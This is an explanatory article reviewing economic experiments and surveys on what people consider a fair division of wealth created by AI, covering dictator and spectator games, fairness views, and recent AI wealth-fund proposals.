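# What people think is a fair division of wealth created by AI

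## What does it mean to ask people for a fair share of AI wealth?

The fair division of AI wealth concerns who should receive the money that AI brings in, and in what shares. AI wealth consists of the profits, the rise in share values and the savings that come from AI systems. Economists, psychologists and pollsters study what ordinary people think is fair, and politicians have begun to make their own proposals. In June 2026 US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent of the largest AI firms' stock and place the shares in a public wealth fund, which holds assets for the public and may pay out the returns. Three days later President Donald Trump said the government might also take stakes in such firms (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Sam Altman, the head of the AI developer OpenAI, had already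 outlined a public fund in April. Such a fund could pay an AI dividend, a regular payment to individuals out of AI wealth.

Experiments on fairness are much older than the debate over AI wealth and involve much smaller sums. Typically, a researcher gives someone a few dollars to divide and records how they divide it. What we can learn about AI wealth from these experiments depends on what kind of gain that wealth is, how the researcher asked the question, and how they combined the answers.

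### What kind of gain is AI wealth?

Much of the older evidence concerns windfalls, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the strict sense, a windfall is a gain that none of the people sharing it produced, such as a banknote found on the pavement or cash an experimenter gives a participant. In the loose sense, it is a gain far larger than anyone's effort explains.

The law article *Windfalls* (Kades, 1999) defines a windfall in the strict sense as a gain that does not depend on work, planning or any other productive activity that society wishes to reward. This definition depends partly on a judgment about what deserves a reward, so two people who agree on how a fortune arose could still disagree on whether it is a windfall.

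*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) uses the loose sense. It proposes that AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. Under its draft formula, a firm owes nothing until its profits pass 0.1 percent of the world's total output. The obligation depends only on the size of the profits relative to the world economy, not on how hard the firm's staff worked.

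AI wealth does not fit the strict sense well. Engineers and researchers worked for it, and investors risked their money. In mid-2026, some of those investors were still far from making a profit. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, according to Lichtenberg, and xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was only nearing its first profitable quarter. The wealth of these three companies therefore consisted mostly of share value, which depends on expected profits. Dividing it would mean dividing shares, along with their risks, because there is not yet a large amount of cash to distribute.

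Other people also have a claim to AI wealth, though companies don't record it in their accounts. Generative models learn from text and other material that people made for their own purposes, and *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI profits as compensation for that labour, which the paper traces back over centuries. O'Keefe and colleagues add that humanity at large will have borne the risks of innovation, so investors are not the only people with something at stake. AI companies' earnings also depend on timing. A company with the same staff and ideas would have earned very little in 1995, before the chips and the online text existed.

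The loose sense fits better, though not exactly. An early employee whose shares have risen a hundredfold did not work a hundred times harder than a peer at another company, but did work, and chose to join a company that might have failed. Calling a gain a windfall in the loose sense also doesn't settle whether people would want to divide it. *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes experiments in which more than 7,000 Americans could move income from the winner of a contest to the runner-up. Many left extreme gaps in place. A winner-take-all contest is probably the closest that experimenters have come to a gain out of proportion to effort, and these results give no reason to assume that people treat such gains as pure luck.

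Most people who would receive an AI dividend have never worked for or invested in an AI company. The payment would be almost a pure windfall for them, apart from anything they wrote that ended up in the training data. The same dollar can therefore be one person's wage, another's return on a risky investment, a late payment for old writing, and luck. Researchers call the reason one person has more than another the source of inequality. They can set this source in a laboratory experiment, but people judging how to divide AI wealth first have to decide what it was.

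### How researchers put the question

In a dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum of money with another and keeps whatever they don't give away. The game measures what people do when fairness costs them money, but it is much less good at revealing what they think is fair. Suppose a participant receives $6 and passes on $2. She may believe that $3 would be fair but want the extra dollar for herself, or she may believe that whoever gets the money first deserves the larger part. According to Fehr and Wu's *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, one of the field's unsolved problems is how to separate, when people's own money is at stake, what they think is fair from how much weight they give it.

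The early games were also limited because participants divided money they had done nothing to earn, which economists call "manna from heaven". Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attitudes to inequality* that every fairness view recommends an equal split of such money, so how people divide it cannot show which view they hold.

A spectator is a participant who divides money between two other people and gains nothing from the choice. The economist James Konow used this method in 2000 with undergraduates in Los Angeles, and later researchers used it with whole populations. *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, is a good example. The experiment paired 1,334 workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and initially gave $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. In some pairs a lottery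 decided who got the $6, and in others it went to the worker who had performed better. Then 2,000 spectators, half of them American and half Norwegian, each learned how one pair's $6 had been assigned and could leave the money where it was or move some of it. The workers received whatever the spectator decided. They never learned who had held the $6 at the start, so spectators didn't need to worry about disappointing anyone. The spectators did not know the workers' nationality.

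A little algebra explains the appeal of the design. Let *s* be the share of the money that the spectator gives to the worker who started with nothing, and let *m* be the share that the spectator thinks fair. Almås and colleagues suppose that a spectator chooses *s* to make the following as large as possible:

V = −(β/2)(s − m)² − c·s

Here β is the weight the spectator puts on fairness, and *c* is the cost of moving money, for instance because some of it is lost in the transfer. The spectator's best choice is *s* = *m* − *c*/β. If moving money costs nothing, then *s* = *m*, and the division the experimenter observes is the one the spectator thinks fair. A dictator loses every dollar they give away, which works like a *c* above zero, so the experimenter can't work out both *m* and β from *s* alone.

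This setup is clear, but it is far from real politics. A spectator who equalises $6 between two strangers pays nothing himself, and might vote differently on a tax he would have to pay. He also has only two people to consider, while redistribution in a country affects millions at once. Fehr and Wu report early evidence that people faced with many incomes look mainly at the very poor, the very rich and those near their own position. In the case of AI, the two workers could be replaced by a founder and a laid-off call-centre agent, a shareholder and a novelist whose books trained the model, or an American and a Kenyan, and the choice of pair may well change the answer.

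Surveys measure support for specific policies. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that level of support for making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (CSAIP, 2026) describes a much broader survey, which measured support for 79 policies and presented respondents with arguments for and against. No other method gets as close to the decisions that governments face. But an answer about a policy can reflect many different beliefs. One person may back the fund because she thinks AI fortunes are mostly luck, and another because he fears for his job. A third may think the fortunes are undeserved but oppose the fund because she does not trust the government to run it.

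*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), the largest study in the field, used two of these methods on the same people to separate the parts of the bundle. About 65,000 people in 60 countries each made a real spectator decision and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that their government should reduce the gap between rich and poor. People who left less inequality between the two workers wanted more redistribution in their country. So did people who thought that luck or family background explained wealth, and these beliefs were uncorrelated with the spectator choices. So two people can have the same sense of fairness and still want different policies because they disagree about how the rich became rich.

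In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found that high stakes did not significantly change the fairness preferences they measured, and concluded that hypothetical questions about realistic situations are informative. This is fairly reassuring, given the common worry that survey respondents have nothing at stake. But the result concerns judgments about who should get what. Support for a particular tax or fund can still drop when people hear who would run it and what it would cost, which is one reason to include opposing arguments, as CSAIP did. CSAIP also warns that the most popular policy may not be the best one.

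### Fairness views, and the number that sums them up

Spectators' choices vary a great deal, but most fit one of three fairness views. A fairness view is a person's rule for which inequalities are acceptable. The table shows the division of the $6 that each view implies.

| Fairness view | Rule | After a lottery | After a contest of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | No inequality between the two people is fair, whatever its source | $3 / $3 | $3 / $3 |
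| Meritocratic | Inequality from performance is fair, inequality from luck is not | $3 / $3 | More than $3 to the better performer |
| Libertarian | The first division is fair, whether luck or performance produced it | $6 / $0 | $6 / $0 |

Experimenters call spectators who let a lottery result stand "libertarian", but these spectators may not hold the full political philosophy. Fehr and Wu define libertarianism by voluntary exchange and respect for property rights, and the spectators may never have thought about either. Researchers estimate how many people hold each view by comparing spectators who judged the results of a lottery with spectators who judged the results of a contest.

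The meritocratic view is the hardest to apply to AI wealth. Egalitarians and libertarians can judge a founder's billions without knowing how they came about, but a meritocrat has to know whether the money came from skill or luck. The earlier list of engineers, investors, writers and lucky dates suggests it came from both. Two meritocrats who agree about what is fair could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

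To compare large groups, researchers turn each division into a number. If the two people end up with *x* and *y*, the implemented inequality is

|x − y| / (x + y)

that is, the gap between the two final payments divided by their total. With a $6 bonus, leaving the money at 6/0 gives 6/6 = 1. A division of 4.5/1.5 gives 3/6 = 0.5, and an equal split of 3/3 gives 0. The size of the sum drops out, so $4.5 billion against $1.5 billion also scores 0.5. Almås and colleagues note that for two people the measure is equivalent to the Gini coefficient, the usual statistic for income inequality in a country, which is why they can set experimental results beside national figures.

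The same average can result from very different views of what is fair. In the American version of the 60-country study, spectators had only the three options above, so each person scored 0, 0.5 or 1. If everyone in a country picked 4.5/1.5, its average would be 0.5. The average would also be 0.5 if half the people left the money at 6/0 and the other half split it 3/3, even though nobody chose the division that 0.5 describes. A policy designed to match the average would suit everyone in the first country but nobody in the second.

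Real data can look like the second country. In the experiment with Americans and Norwegians, spectators could move money a dollar at a time when moving it was free. Across all versions of the experiment, 52.8 percent of them divided the money equally and 23.6 percent moved nothing. The worker who began with nothing received 34 percent of the total on average, which is close to a split of $4 and $2, but fewer than a quarter of the spectators could have chosen that split or one like it.

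Hufe and Weishaar, on the other hand, found that most of their respondents held intermediate positions, with fewer strict egalitarians or libertarians. The two results need not conflict, because somebody who splits a lottery prize equally but lets the winner of a contest keep everything holds an intermediate view while making an extreme choice each time. Averages can also mislead in comparisons between countries. In *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, a study of beliefs about fair pay, Bechert and Osberg (2026) found that the important differences lay in minorities who accept more inequality than the egalitarian majorities around them. A national average hides these minorities, so the share of people who chose each division is usually more informative than the mean.

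Asking people how to divide AI wealth raises factual questions about which divisions they judge fair, how much they agree across countries, and whether it matters to them that a machine did the work. The harder question is how much those judgments should count when AI developers promise to share their gains or write the principles their systems should follow.

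## How do people divide money that nobody earned?

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how people divide money that nobody earned, mostly with the dictator game. Many people share equally, but how many depends heavily on seemingly minor details of the game.

### From two choices to the whole range

The dictator game grew out of the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many proposers offered half, perhaps because they thought it fair, perhaps because they feared the other player would reject a lower offer.

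Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, separated the two motives by removing the recipient's veto. They had 161 psychology students at Cornell University choose between splitting $20 evenly with an anonymous classmate and keeping $18 while giving the classmate $2. The even split was the choice of 122 students (76 percent).

Later games produced far fewer equal splits, and the earlier study's design explains part of the gap. A student who would have liked to keep $13 had to choose between $10 and $18. The stakes were also low, because the researchers paid only eight randomly drawn pairs, about one student in ten. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, found in an online version with 1,195 participants that hypothetical choices clustered around the equal split more than paid ones did.

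Forsythe and colleagues (1994) used real money and let dictators choose from a wider range of divisions. The average gift was about 20 percent of the sum. In a typical game of this kind, about a third of dictators give nothing, about a fifth give exactly half, and most of the rest give something in between. The equal splitters account for 10 of the 20 percentage points, so the middle group, nearly half of all players, must give roughly $2 out of $10 each. The average therefore describes only the middle group well. *Dictator games*, a meta-analysis by Engel (2011) that pooled the published experiments, found a somewhat higher average of about 28 percent.

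### A model of the choice

The best-known attempt to explain such behaviour is a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In the model, people care about their own money but also dislike inequality. Suppose a dictator keeps *x* and gives *y*, and *x* is at least as large as *y*. The dictator's satisfaction is

U = x − b(x − y)

where *b* measures how much it bothers the dictator to be ahead. With $10 to divide, *y* is 10 − *x*, so

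U = x − b(2x − 10) = (1 − 2b)x + 10b

Each extra dollar the dictator keeps adds a dollar to *x* but widens the gap by two. If *b* is below 0.5, the extra dollar is always worth it and the dictator keeps everything. If *b* is above 0.5, it is never worth it and the dictator splits equally. (Going below $5 makes no sense either, because the full model includes a separate dislike of being behind.)

A dictator with *b* = 0.4 gets a U of 6 from keeping all $10, 5.6 from giving $2, and 5 from giving $5. With *b* = 0.6 the order reverses, and the values are 4, 4.4 and 5. Giving $2 can be a best choice only when *b* is exactly 0.5, and then every gift from nothing to half is equally good.

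The model therefore explains why some people give nothing and others give half, but not why a large group gives something in between. It could explain that group if it assumed that small departures from the fair share hardly matter and large ones matter a lot, as in the formula for spectators that Almås and colleagues use. A dictator who thinks half is fair may then stop at $2 or $3. But near the equal split, the last few cents barely improve fairness and still cost the dictator money, so someone with these preferences would always stop just short of half. Yet about a fifth of dictators give exactly half, so something about an equal split must attract them.

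The model also uses equality as its reference point. Almås and colleagues observe that this was reasonable for the experiments Fehr and Schmidt discussed, in which nobody had earned the money.

### When somebody has earned something

In two bargaining experiments in the 1980s, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer tested whether people divide money differently when one of them has earned a right to it. In the first, pairs bargained face to face over $14, and a random draw gave one member of each pair the right to take $12 if they could not agree. All 12 pairs split the money evenly, so each person with that right got $5 less than they could have taken. In the second, the right went to the winner of a simple game, and the instructions stressed that the winner had earned it. Only 4 of 22 pairs split equally, and the winners took $12.52 on average.

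*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991 working paper, published in a journal in 1994) then applied the idea to the dictator game. Groups of 12 people answered ten questions on current events, and the six with the best scores became the dictators. Each dictator played a seller who named a price that divided $10, and the buyer had to accept it. Only 4 percent of these dictators gave $4 and none gave $5, whereas about 20 percent of dictators in the game by Forsythe and colleagues gave $4 or more. The sale framing may explain some of that difference, but when both versions of the game were framed as a sale, gifts were still significantly lower with the quiz than without it.

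The dictators earned their role through the quiz, which had nothing to do with where the $10 came from. Earning the role was still enough to make most of them feel entitled to the larger part of the money.

In *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002), people divided money they had earned. When their choices were also completely anonymous, even to the experimenter, 95 percent kept everything, as a theory of pure self-interest predicts. In an earlier anonymous game with unearned money, about 40 percent shared.

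Wording can also affect whether people think the money is theirs. Forsythe and colleagues told participants that a sum was "provisionally allocated" to each pair. Hoffman and colleagues point out that this phrase gives neither person a clear right to the money. Dictators who read it may have seen an equal split as dividing common property rather than giving away their own money.

### Fairness, or doing what seems expected?

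Dictators know that a researcher will see their choice. They may share because they don't want to look greedy, or because being handed $10 and asked whether to give some to a stranger seems like a request to share. Hoffman and colleagues tried to remove this pressure by making the choice untraceable. Each dictator took an envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a cardboard box. Most envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, but two in each session held only blank slips. The dictator took out any ten pieces of paper and sealed the rest inside. Every returned envelope was equally thick, and one returned without money might have had none to begin with.

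Of 36 dictators, two-thirds left nothing and only two left $5. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people give in dictator games mostly because they care what others think, and much less because they privately value fairness.

The economist John List raised a different objection. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the most selfish option, so dictators may give a little just to avoid choosing it. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) tested this by giving each student $5 and each dictator another $5, then varying whether dictators could also take money from their partner. In a fourth version, everyone first spent 30 minutes sorting mail for a charity, and List told them that dictators had earned $10 for this and partners $5.

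| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to partner | Average final payments (dictator / partner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $8.67 / $6.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $9.67 / $5.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $12.48 / $2.52 |
| Give or take up to $5, after working | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $11.00 / $4.00 |

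These results are hard to explain with a model in which people only have a fixed dislike of inequality. In such a model, a dictator who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing should still prefer it when a third option is added, but the option to take a single dollar halved the share of givers. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar effect with dictators who could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of a taking option, but when Zhang and Ortmann rechecked it in 2014, they found that the option reduced giving substantially. The rest of Engel's analysis held up.

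Both objections have good replies, though none of these shows that the size of the gift is a sound measure of fairness. Dictators who could take $5 took about half that on average, which means many passed up money they could have had. After the mail-sorting task, 31 of 47 neither gave nor took, which looks like respect for what each person had earned. In the envelope experiment, a third of dictators left something even though nobody could know they had done so.

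In the second stage of the Cornell experiment, students could share $10 equally with someone who had chosen the even split, or $12 equally with someone who had kept $18. The first option cost the student a dollar, and 74 percent chose it. Even among students who had kept $18 themselves, 31 percent did so. Some may have wanted to look good to the researchers, but they would have had to believe that rewarding an even split looks good.

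People who share in the dictator game only because it seems expected must have some idea of how much is expected, and for unearned money that is usually half. When researchers in Zurich asked students who had never played the game what a fair choice would be, the most common answer was an equal split. So the game is a better guide to which division people consider fair when nobody has earned the money than to how much they will give up for fairness, which it measures poorly.

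### Spectators and larger sums

Just over half of the spectators in the American and Norwegian experiment, who had no money of their own at stake, split the $6 equally. Spectators left less inequality when a lottery had decided who held the money than when performance had. Most people evidently don't think that having the money first gives a lottery winner much of a claim to it.

Almås and colleagues also tested whether spectators would equalise when doing so reduced the total. In one version, a lottery again assigned the $6, but every dollar given to the poorer worker cost the richer one $2, so full equality left each worker with $2 and the other $2 was lost. This cost made no significant difference to how much inequality Americans accepted, and only a weakly significant one among Norwegians. In the 60-country study, people accepted more inequality when redistribution was costly, but this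 effect was much smaller than the effect of learning that the richer worker had performed better.

All these sums are small, and people might be less generous with larger ones. *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* describes an experiment in which participants promised a share of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prizes were €5, €100 or €1,000, with about 170 people in each group. The share they promised fell as the prize grew, but it was about 20 percent even at €1,000, roughly a month's pay for people of their age. The number who promised exactly half hardly changed, but promises of the whole prize, which were common at low stakes, disappeared as the prize grew.

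In the largest gift in this literature, two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, the recipients spent an average of over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity. The researchers asked half of them to report their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. The two groups spent similar amounts on others, although the researchers had expected publicity to increase generosity.

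This is the best evidence that sharing a windfall is not just an effect of tiny stakes or an audience, but it is weaker evidence about fairness. Big Think reports that the researchers recruited through TED's social media channels, so the participants were not a random sample. They had to spend everything within three months and could not save or invest it, which removed the most obvious selfish use of $10,000. Spending on others included things the giver also enjoyed, such as a shared holiday or dinner. Participants also chose whom to help, often people they knew, whereas the recipient in a dictator game is an anonymous stranger. Taking one's family on holiday is generous, but it doesn't show how someone would divide money between two people with equal claims.

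People commonly consider an equal split fair when neither person has a better claim to the money. AI wealth doesn't clearly meet that condition, because several groups can claim to have contributed to it. Using the dictator game to argue for equal AI dividends therefore assumes that these claims don't count for much. But the experiments with earned money don't settle the matter in shareholders' favour either. Answering ten questions about current events was enough to make dictators keep most of $10 that they had done nothing to produce, so people can feel they have earned money after doing very little.

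## When do people accept that one person gets more?

People base competing claims to AI wealth on skill, chosen risk, good timing and knowledge inherited from others. Economists have run experiments on something close to each of these.

### A choice and a lucky rate of return

Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, ran a dictator game in which the players first produced the money they divided. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about $50, to invest in two games. The students chose how much to invest, but the researchers randomly decided whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. The researchers then paired the students. Each student saw what both had invested and earned, and proposed how to divide the total.

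A student's earnings therefore depended partly on a choice and partly on luck. An egalitarian would split the total equally. A libertarian, in this experiment, would let both students keep what they had produced. A third group, which the researchers called liberal egalitarians, would divide the total in proportion to the investments. Their view is close to the meritocratic one, because they hold people responsible for how much they invested but not for their rate of return. The table shows how many kroner student A should get under each view in four cases.

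| A's investment and return | B's investment and return | Total | Egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, doubled | 100, doubled | 600 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 100, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 600 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 200, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 800 |
| 200, doubled | 100, quadrupled | 800 | 400 | 533 | 400 |

It was difficult to work out how many students held each view because they had their own money at stake. Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the three views required. The average offer, 27 percent of the total, did not help distinguish the views either. Under every view, the two students' fair shares add up to the whole sum, so the average fair offer is half.

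The researchers solved this with a model much like the one for spectators. A student who thinks that *m* is her own fair share keeps

y = m + γX/β

where *X* is the total, γ is the weight she puts on money and β is the weight she puts on fairness. The extra amount she keeps does not depend on who invested what. Her fair share *m* does, and it changes in a different way under each view. If students keep more when only their rate of return is higher, for example, some of them must be libertarians.

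The researchers estimated that 43.5 percent of the students were egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. The sample was small and the margins of error wide, so there could easily be more liberal egalitarians than egalitarians. The students also differed in how much they cared about fairness. About 35 percent gave it so little weight that their most common choice was to offer nothing, while another 35 percent acted mostly in line with their view of what was fair.

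The results do not clearly show that students simply adopted whichever view of fairness paid them most. Doing so would have justified keeping 59 percent of the total on average, instead of 50 percent, in cases where the views disagreed. Students asked for 73 percent in those cases and 71 percent in the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Luck, merit and the cost of sharing

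The American and Norwegian spectators did not face this temptation. The table compares their choices in the three versions of the experiment, which Almås and colleagues called Luck (the lottery), Merit (the contest of performance) and Efficiency (the lottery in which moving money reduced the total).

| | Luck | Merit | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average implemented inequality, United States | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
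| Average implemented inequality, Norway | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Spectators who split equally, United States | 53.5% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Spectators who split equally, Norway | 78.4% | 35.6% | 76.0% |

The American averages correspond to a split of about $4.10 and $1.90 after a lottery and about $4.70 and $1.30 after a contest of performance. So even after a contest, Americans on average moved some money to the worse performer. Merit had about as large an effect in Norway, where spectators left less inequality in every version of the experiment.

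Nationality mattered more than politics. Norwegian conservatives left less inequality on average (0.32) than Americans who were not conservative (0.40).

The cost of redistribution may have a larger effect on the choices of people with more economic power. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with MBA students at an elite American university. The students left more inequality in place than the average American did, whether luck or merit had caused it, and they responded far more strongly to the cost of moving money. If AI company founders and investors think as these students do, they will care much more than the public about the cost of redistribution.

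### Counting the people who hold each view

The researchers randomly assigned each spectator in the American and Norwegian experiment to only one treatment. Someone who split the $6 equally after a lottery could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, so Almås and colleagues estimated the size of each group by comparing spectators' choices across treatments.

Suppose that 70 percent of spectators in the Merit treatment give more to the better performer and 30 percent split equally. In the Luck treatment, 20 percent leave everything with the lottery winner and 80 percent split equally. The 30 percent who split equally even in the Merit treatment count as egalitarians, and the 20 percent who let the lottery result stand count as libertarians. The share of meritocrats is the 70 percent who favour the better performer minus the 20 percent who favour the lottery winner, or 50 percent.

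The three groups add up to 100 percent only because nobody in this example chooses a split between equal shares and giving the winner everything. If another 10 percent of spectators in the Luck treatment had given the winner $4 and the loser $2, 30 percent would have given the winner more. The estimate for meritocrats would fall to 40 percent, and 10 percent would fit none of the three views.

The method works only if anyone who splits equally after a contest would also do so after a lottery, and anyone who lets a lottery winner keep everything would let a better performer keep everything too. This is plausible for most people, but some might trust a lottery because it favours no one and distrust the experimenter's measure of performance. They would look like libertarians after a lottery and egalitarians after a contest. If 5 percent of people in the example thought this way, the true share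 of meritocrats would be 55 percent, not 50.

By this method, meritocrats were the largest group in both countries, at 37.5 percent in the United States and 42.5 percent in Norway, a difference that was not statistically significant. Americans were about twice as likely as Norwegians to be libertarians (29.4 versus 13.8 percent) and less than half as likely to be egalitarians (15.3 versus 35.6 percent). About 18 percent of Americans and 8 percent of Norwegians did not fit any of these views.

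These shares depend heavily on how the study is designed. Freyer and Guenther (2025), in *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*, asked each of 543 Americans to judge both luck and effort, so they could classify each person directly. They counted 76 percent as meritocrats, 21 percent as libertarians and only 3 percent as egalitarians. Their study divided $10 between workers in proportion to the tasks each had completed, whereas Almås and colleagues gave the better performer everything. Someone who thinks a split of $6 and nothing is excessive may be happy with $6 and $4. Judging luck and effort one after the other may also have encouraged people to treat them differently.

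Most people in every one of these groups of spectators accepted that better work should earn more, and that finding transfers well to the part of AI wealth that comes from skill. The findings are a weaker guide to how much more people would accept. In the study by Almås and colleagues, the two workers had done the same task, and spectators knew who had performed better but not by how much. An AI researcher and a teacher do different work, and the gap between their incomes can be thousands of times wider than any gap a spectator has judged.

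### Risks that people chose to take

An investor in an AI company chooses to take a risk but does not control the outcome. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) studied this kind of case by letting people choose between a sure payment and a gamble. The researchers then paired participants and let either one of the two or a spectator redistribute the pair's earnings.

Suppose Ann takes a sure $10, while Ben and Carl each bet on a coin toss that pays $30 or nothing. Ben wins and Carl loses. Someone who cares only about whether people had the same chances will leave all three payments alone. Someone who cares only about results will want to equalise them. A third person may think Ben and Carl should end up with $15 each because they made the same choice, while Ann, who chose differently, should keep her $10.

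Cappelen, Konow and colleagues found that many people judged fairness only by the chances each person had beforehand. Most participants still favoured some redistribution once the results were known, and many distinguished inequality caused by luck from inequality caused by choice. Spectators and people with their own money at stake showed the same pattern.

This gives investors in successful AI companies a fairly good claim against people who kept their money in a savings account. Their claim is weaker against investors who took the same risk on a company that failed. But everyone in the experiment could choose the gamble. Early shares in private AI companies went mostly to venture funds, employees and rich individuals, so a typical saver never had that choice. *Just Luck* is therefore only suggestive about AI investors, because people who accept unequal results when everyone had the same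 chance may not accept them when most people couldn't invest.

### Head starts

Timing is hard to separate from skill, since an AI founder may have worked brilliantly and also started in the one decade when the work could be profitable. In a survey reported in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2024), Americans named unequal opportunities as the most important influence on economic success. The researchers then tested whether people account for such advantages when they divide money.

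Researchers paired 2,400 online workers to compete at encoding words, with $5 for the winner and nothing for the loser, and 1,170 Americans acted as spectators. For some spectators, luck took the form of a stated chance that a coin toss, rather than performance, decided the winner. For others, it was a random multiplier between 1 and 4 applied to each worker's output. A worker who encoded 10 words with a multiplier of 3 scored 30 and beat one who encoded 20 words with a multiplier of 1.2 and scored 24. The spectators knew the chance of a coin toss, or the two multipliers, but not how many words anyone had encoded.

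A meritocrat in this position has to guess. Let *f* be the share that a spectator would give to the worse performer, and let *p* be the probability that the winner really performed better. In the researchers' model, the spectator should give the loser

r = p·f + (1 − p)(1 − f)

These examples assume that *f* is 20 percent. If the better performer certainly won, the loser should get 20 percent. If the result was pure chance, *p* is one half and the loser should get 50 percent. If there is a 75 percent chance that the better performer won (*p* = 0.75), the loser should get 35 percent.

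When there was no doubt that the better worker had won, spectators gave the loser 13.1 percent in the coin-toss version and 17.9 percent in the multiplier version. When there was a 25 to 30 percent chance that the better worker had lost, the coin-toss group should have given about 33 percent and the multiplier group about 36 percent, by the formula and these numbers. The coin-toss group gave 34.5 percent, but the multiplier group gave only 22.8 percent.

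Preuss and colleagues traced this gap to a mistake about probability. Most workers performed at similar levels, so even a small advantage in the multiplier often changed who won. Spectators instead reacted as if each increase in the advantage mattered about equally. When the researchers told them how likely it was that the winner had encoded more words, the gap between the two versions shrank. (Neither group was perfect. The coin-toss group stopped increasing the loser's share at about a third, even when the result was pure chance.)

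People often accept head starts even when they can see them, so uncertainty is not the whole explanation. In *Difficult Merits*, Drucker (2025) randomly gave American participants easy, medium or hard encoding tasks. In 15 minutes, people with easy tasks completed an average of 96 and people with hard tasks completed 48. The spectators who divided the earnings knew how hard each person's tasks had been. Drucker estimated that 55 percent of them accepted the gap in performance anyway, while 25 percent compensated the person with the harder tasks. On average, spectators raised the disadvantaged person's share from 39 to 44 percent.

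When participants divided their own earnings, those with harder tasks took extra for themselves. After Drucker accounted for how much each person had produced, those with easier tasks kept as much as they would have with a partner whose task was equally easy. Participants were more self-serving than the Norwegian students, which is a reason to be careful about letting people with a head start judge how much that advantage was worth.

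In a second experiment, everyone had equally difficult tasks but some people were naturally faster. Drucker estimated that nobody compensated the slower ones, perhaps because people may regard talent as part of the person. But Drucker also describes an experiment by Pogliano in which spectators gave more to weaker performers after learning that genes play a large role in mathematical ability, so learning where talent comes from can evidently change how people judge it.

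Circumstances can also affect how hard someone tries. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023) studied workers who were randomly assigned different rates of pay, which led some to work much harder than others. American spectators rewarded effort in the same way whether a worker had been encouraged by high pay or discouraged by low pay. Drucker reports that a significant share of spectators did care about the unequal rates after learning how the workers would have performed with equal pay. In Dong, Huang and Lien (2022), participants could find out with a little effort whether opportunities had been unequal, but a substantial number chose not to.

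Together these experiments suggest that people may credit AI founders with more merit than their own principles would justify, because they underestimate how much a small lead matters. This inference is tentative, because the multiplier in an experiment is a known number, and nobody can calculate the multiplier for having studied machine learning in 2012. People may also dislike technology billionaires more than they dislike a stranger with an easier encoding task, which would push their judgment in the opposite direction.

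### Gains from someone else's work

AI companies also profit from mathematics, software and writing that other people produced. The closest experiments study cases where one person earns money and another receives it. These cases are difficult for meritocrats because the person who worked deserves a reward, but the person who received the money did nothing to earn it.

Freyer and Guenther used pairs of real-life friends to test whether people accept inequality that comes from a friend's effort. The division of $10 between two people depended on their own work in some cases and on the work of a friend of each in others. Spectators removed about 5 percent of the gap when it came from people's own effort, 8 percent when it came from their friends' effort, and about 80 percent when it came from a lottery. So most people treated a friend's effort almost like the recipient's own.

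*Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice* (Lu, 2024) found that Americans accepted much less inequality when it came from parents' transfers than when it came from students' own performance. In the experiment, Chinese university students and their parents completed tasks, and a parent who had earned 15 points could pass 6 of them to the student. American and Chinese spectators then divided money between a student who had received such a transfer and one who had not. Even when parents had earned the money through merit, Americans accepted slightly less inequality than when a student had won it in a lottery. Chinese spectators disliked such transfers only mildly.

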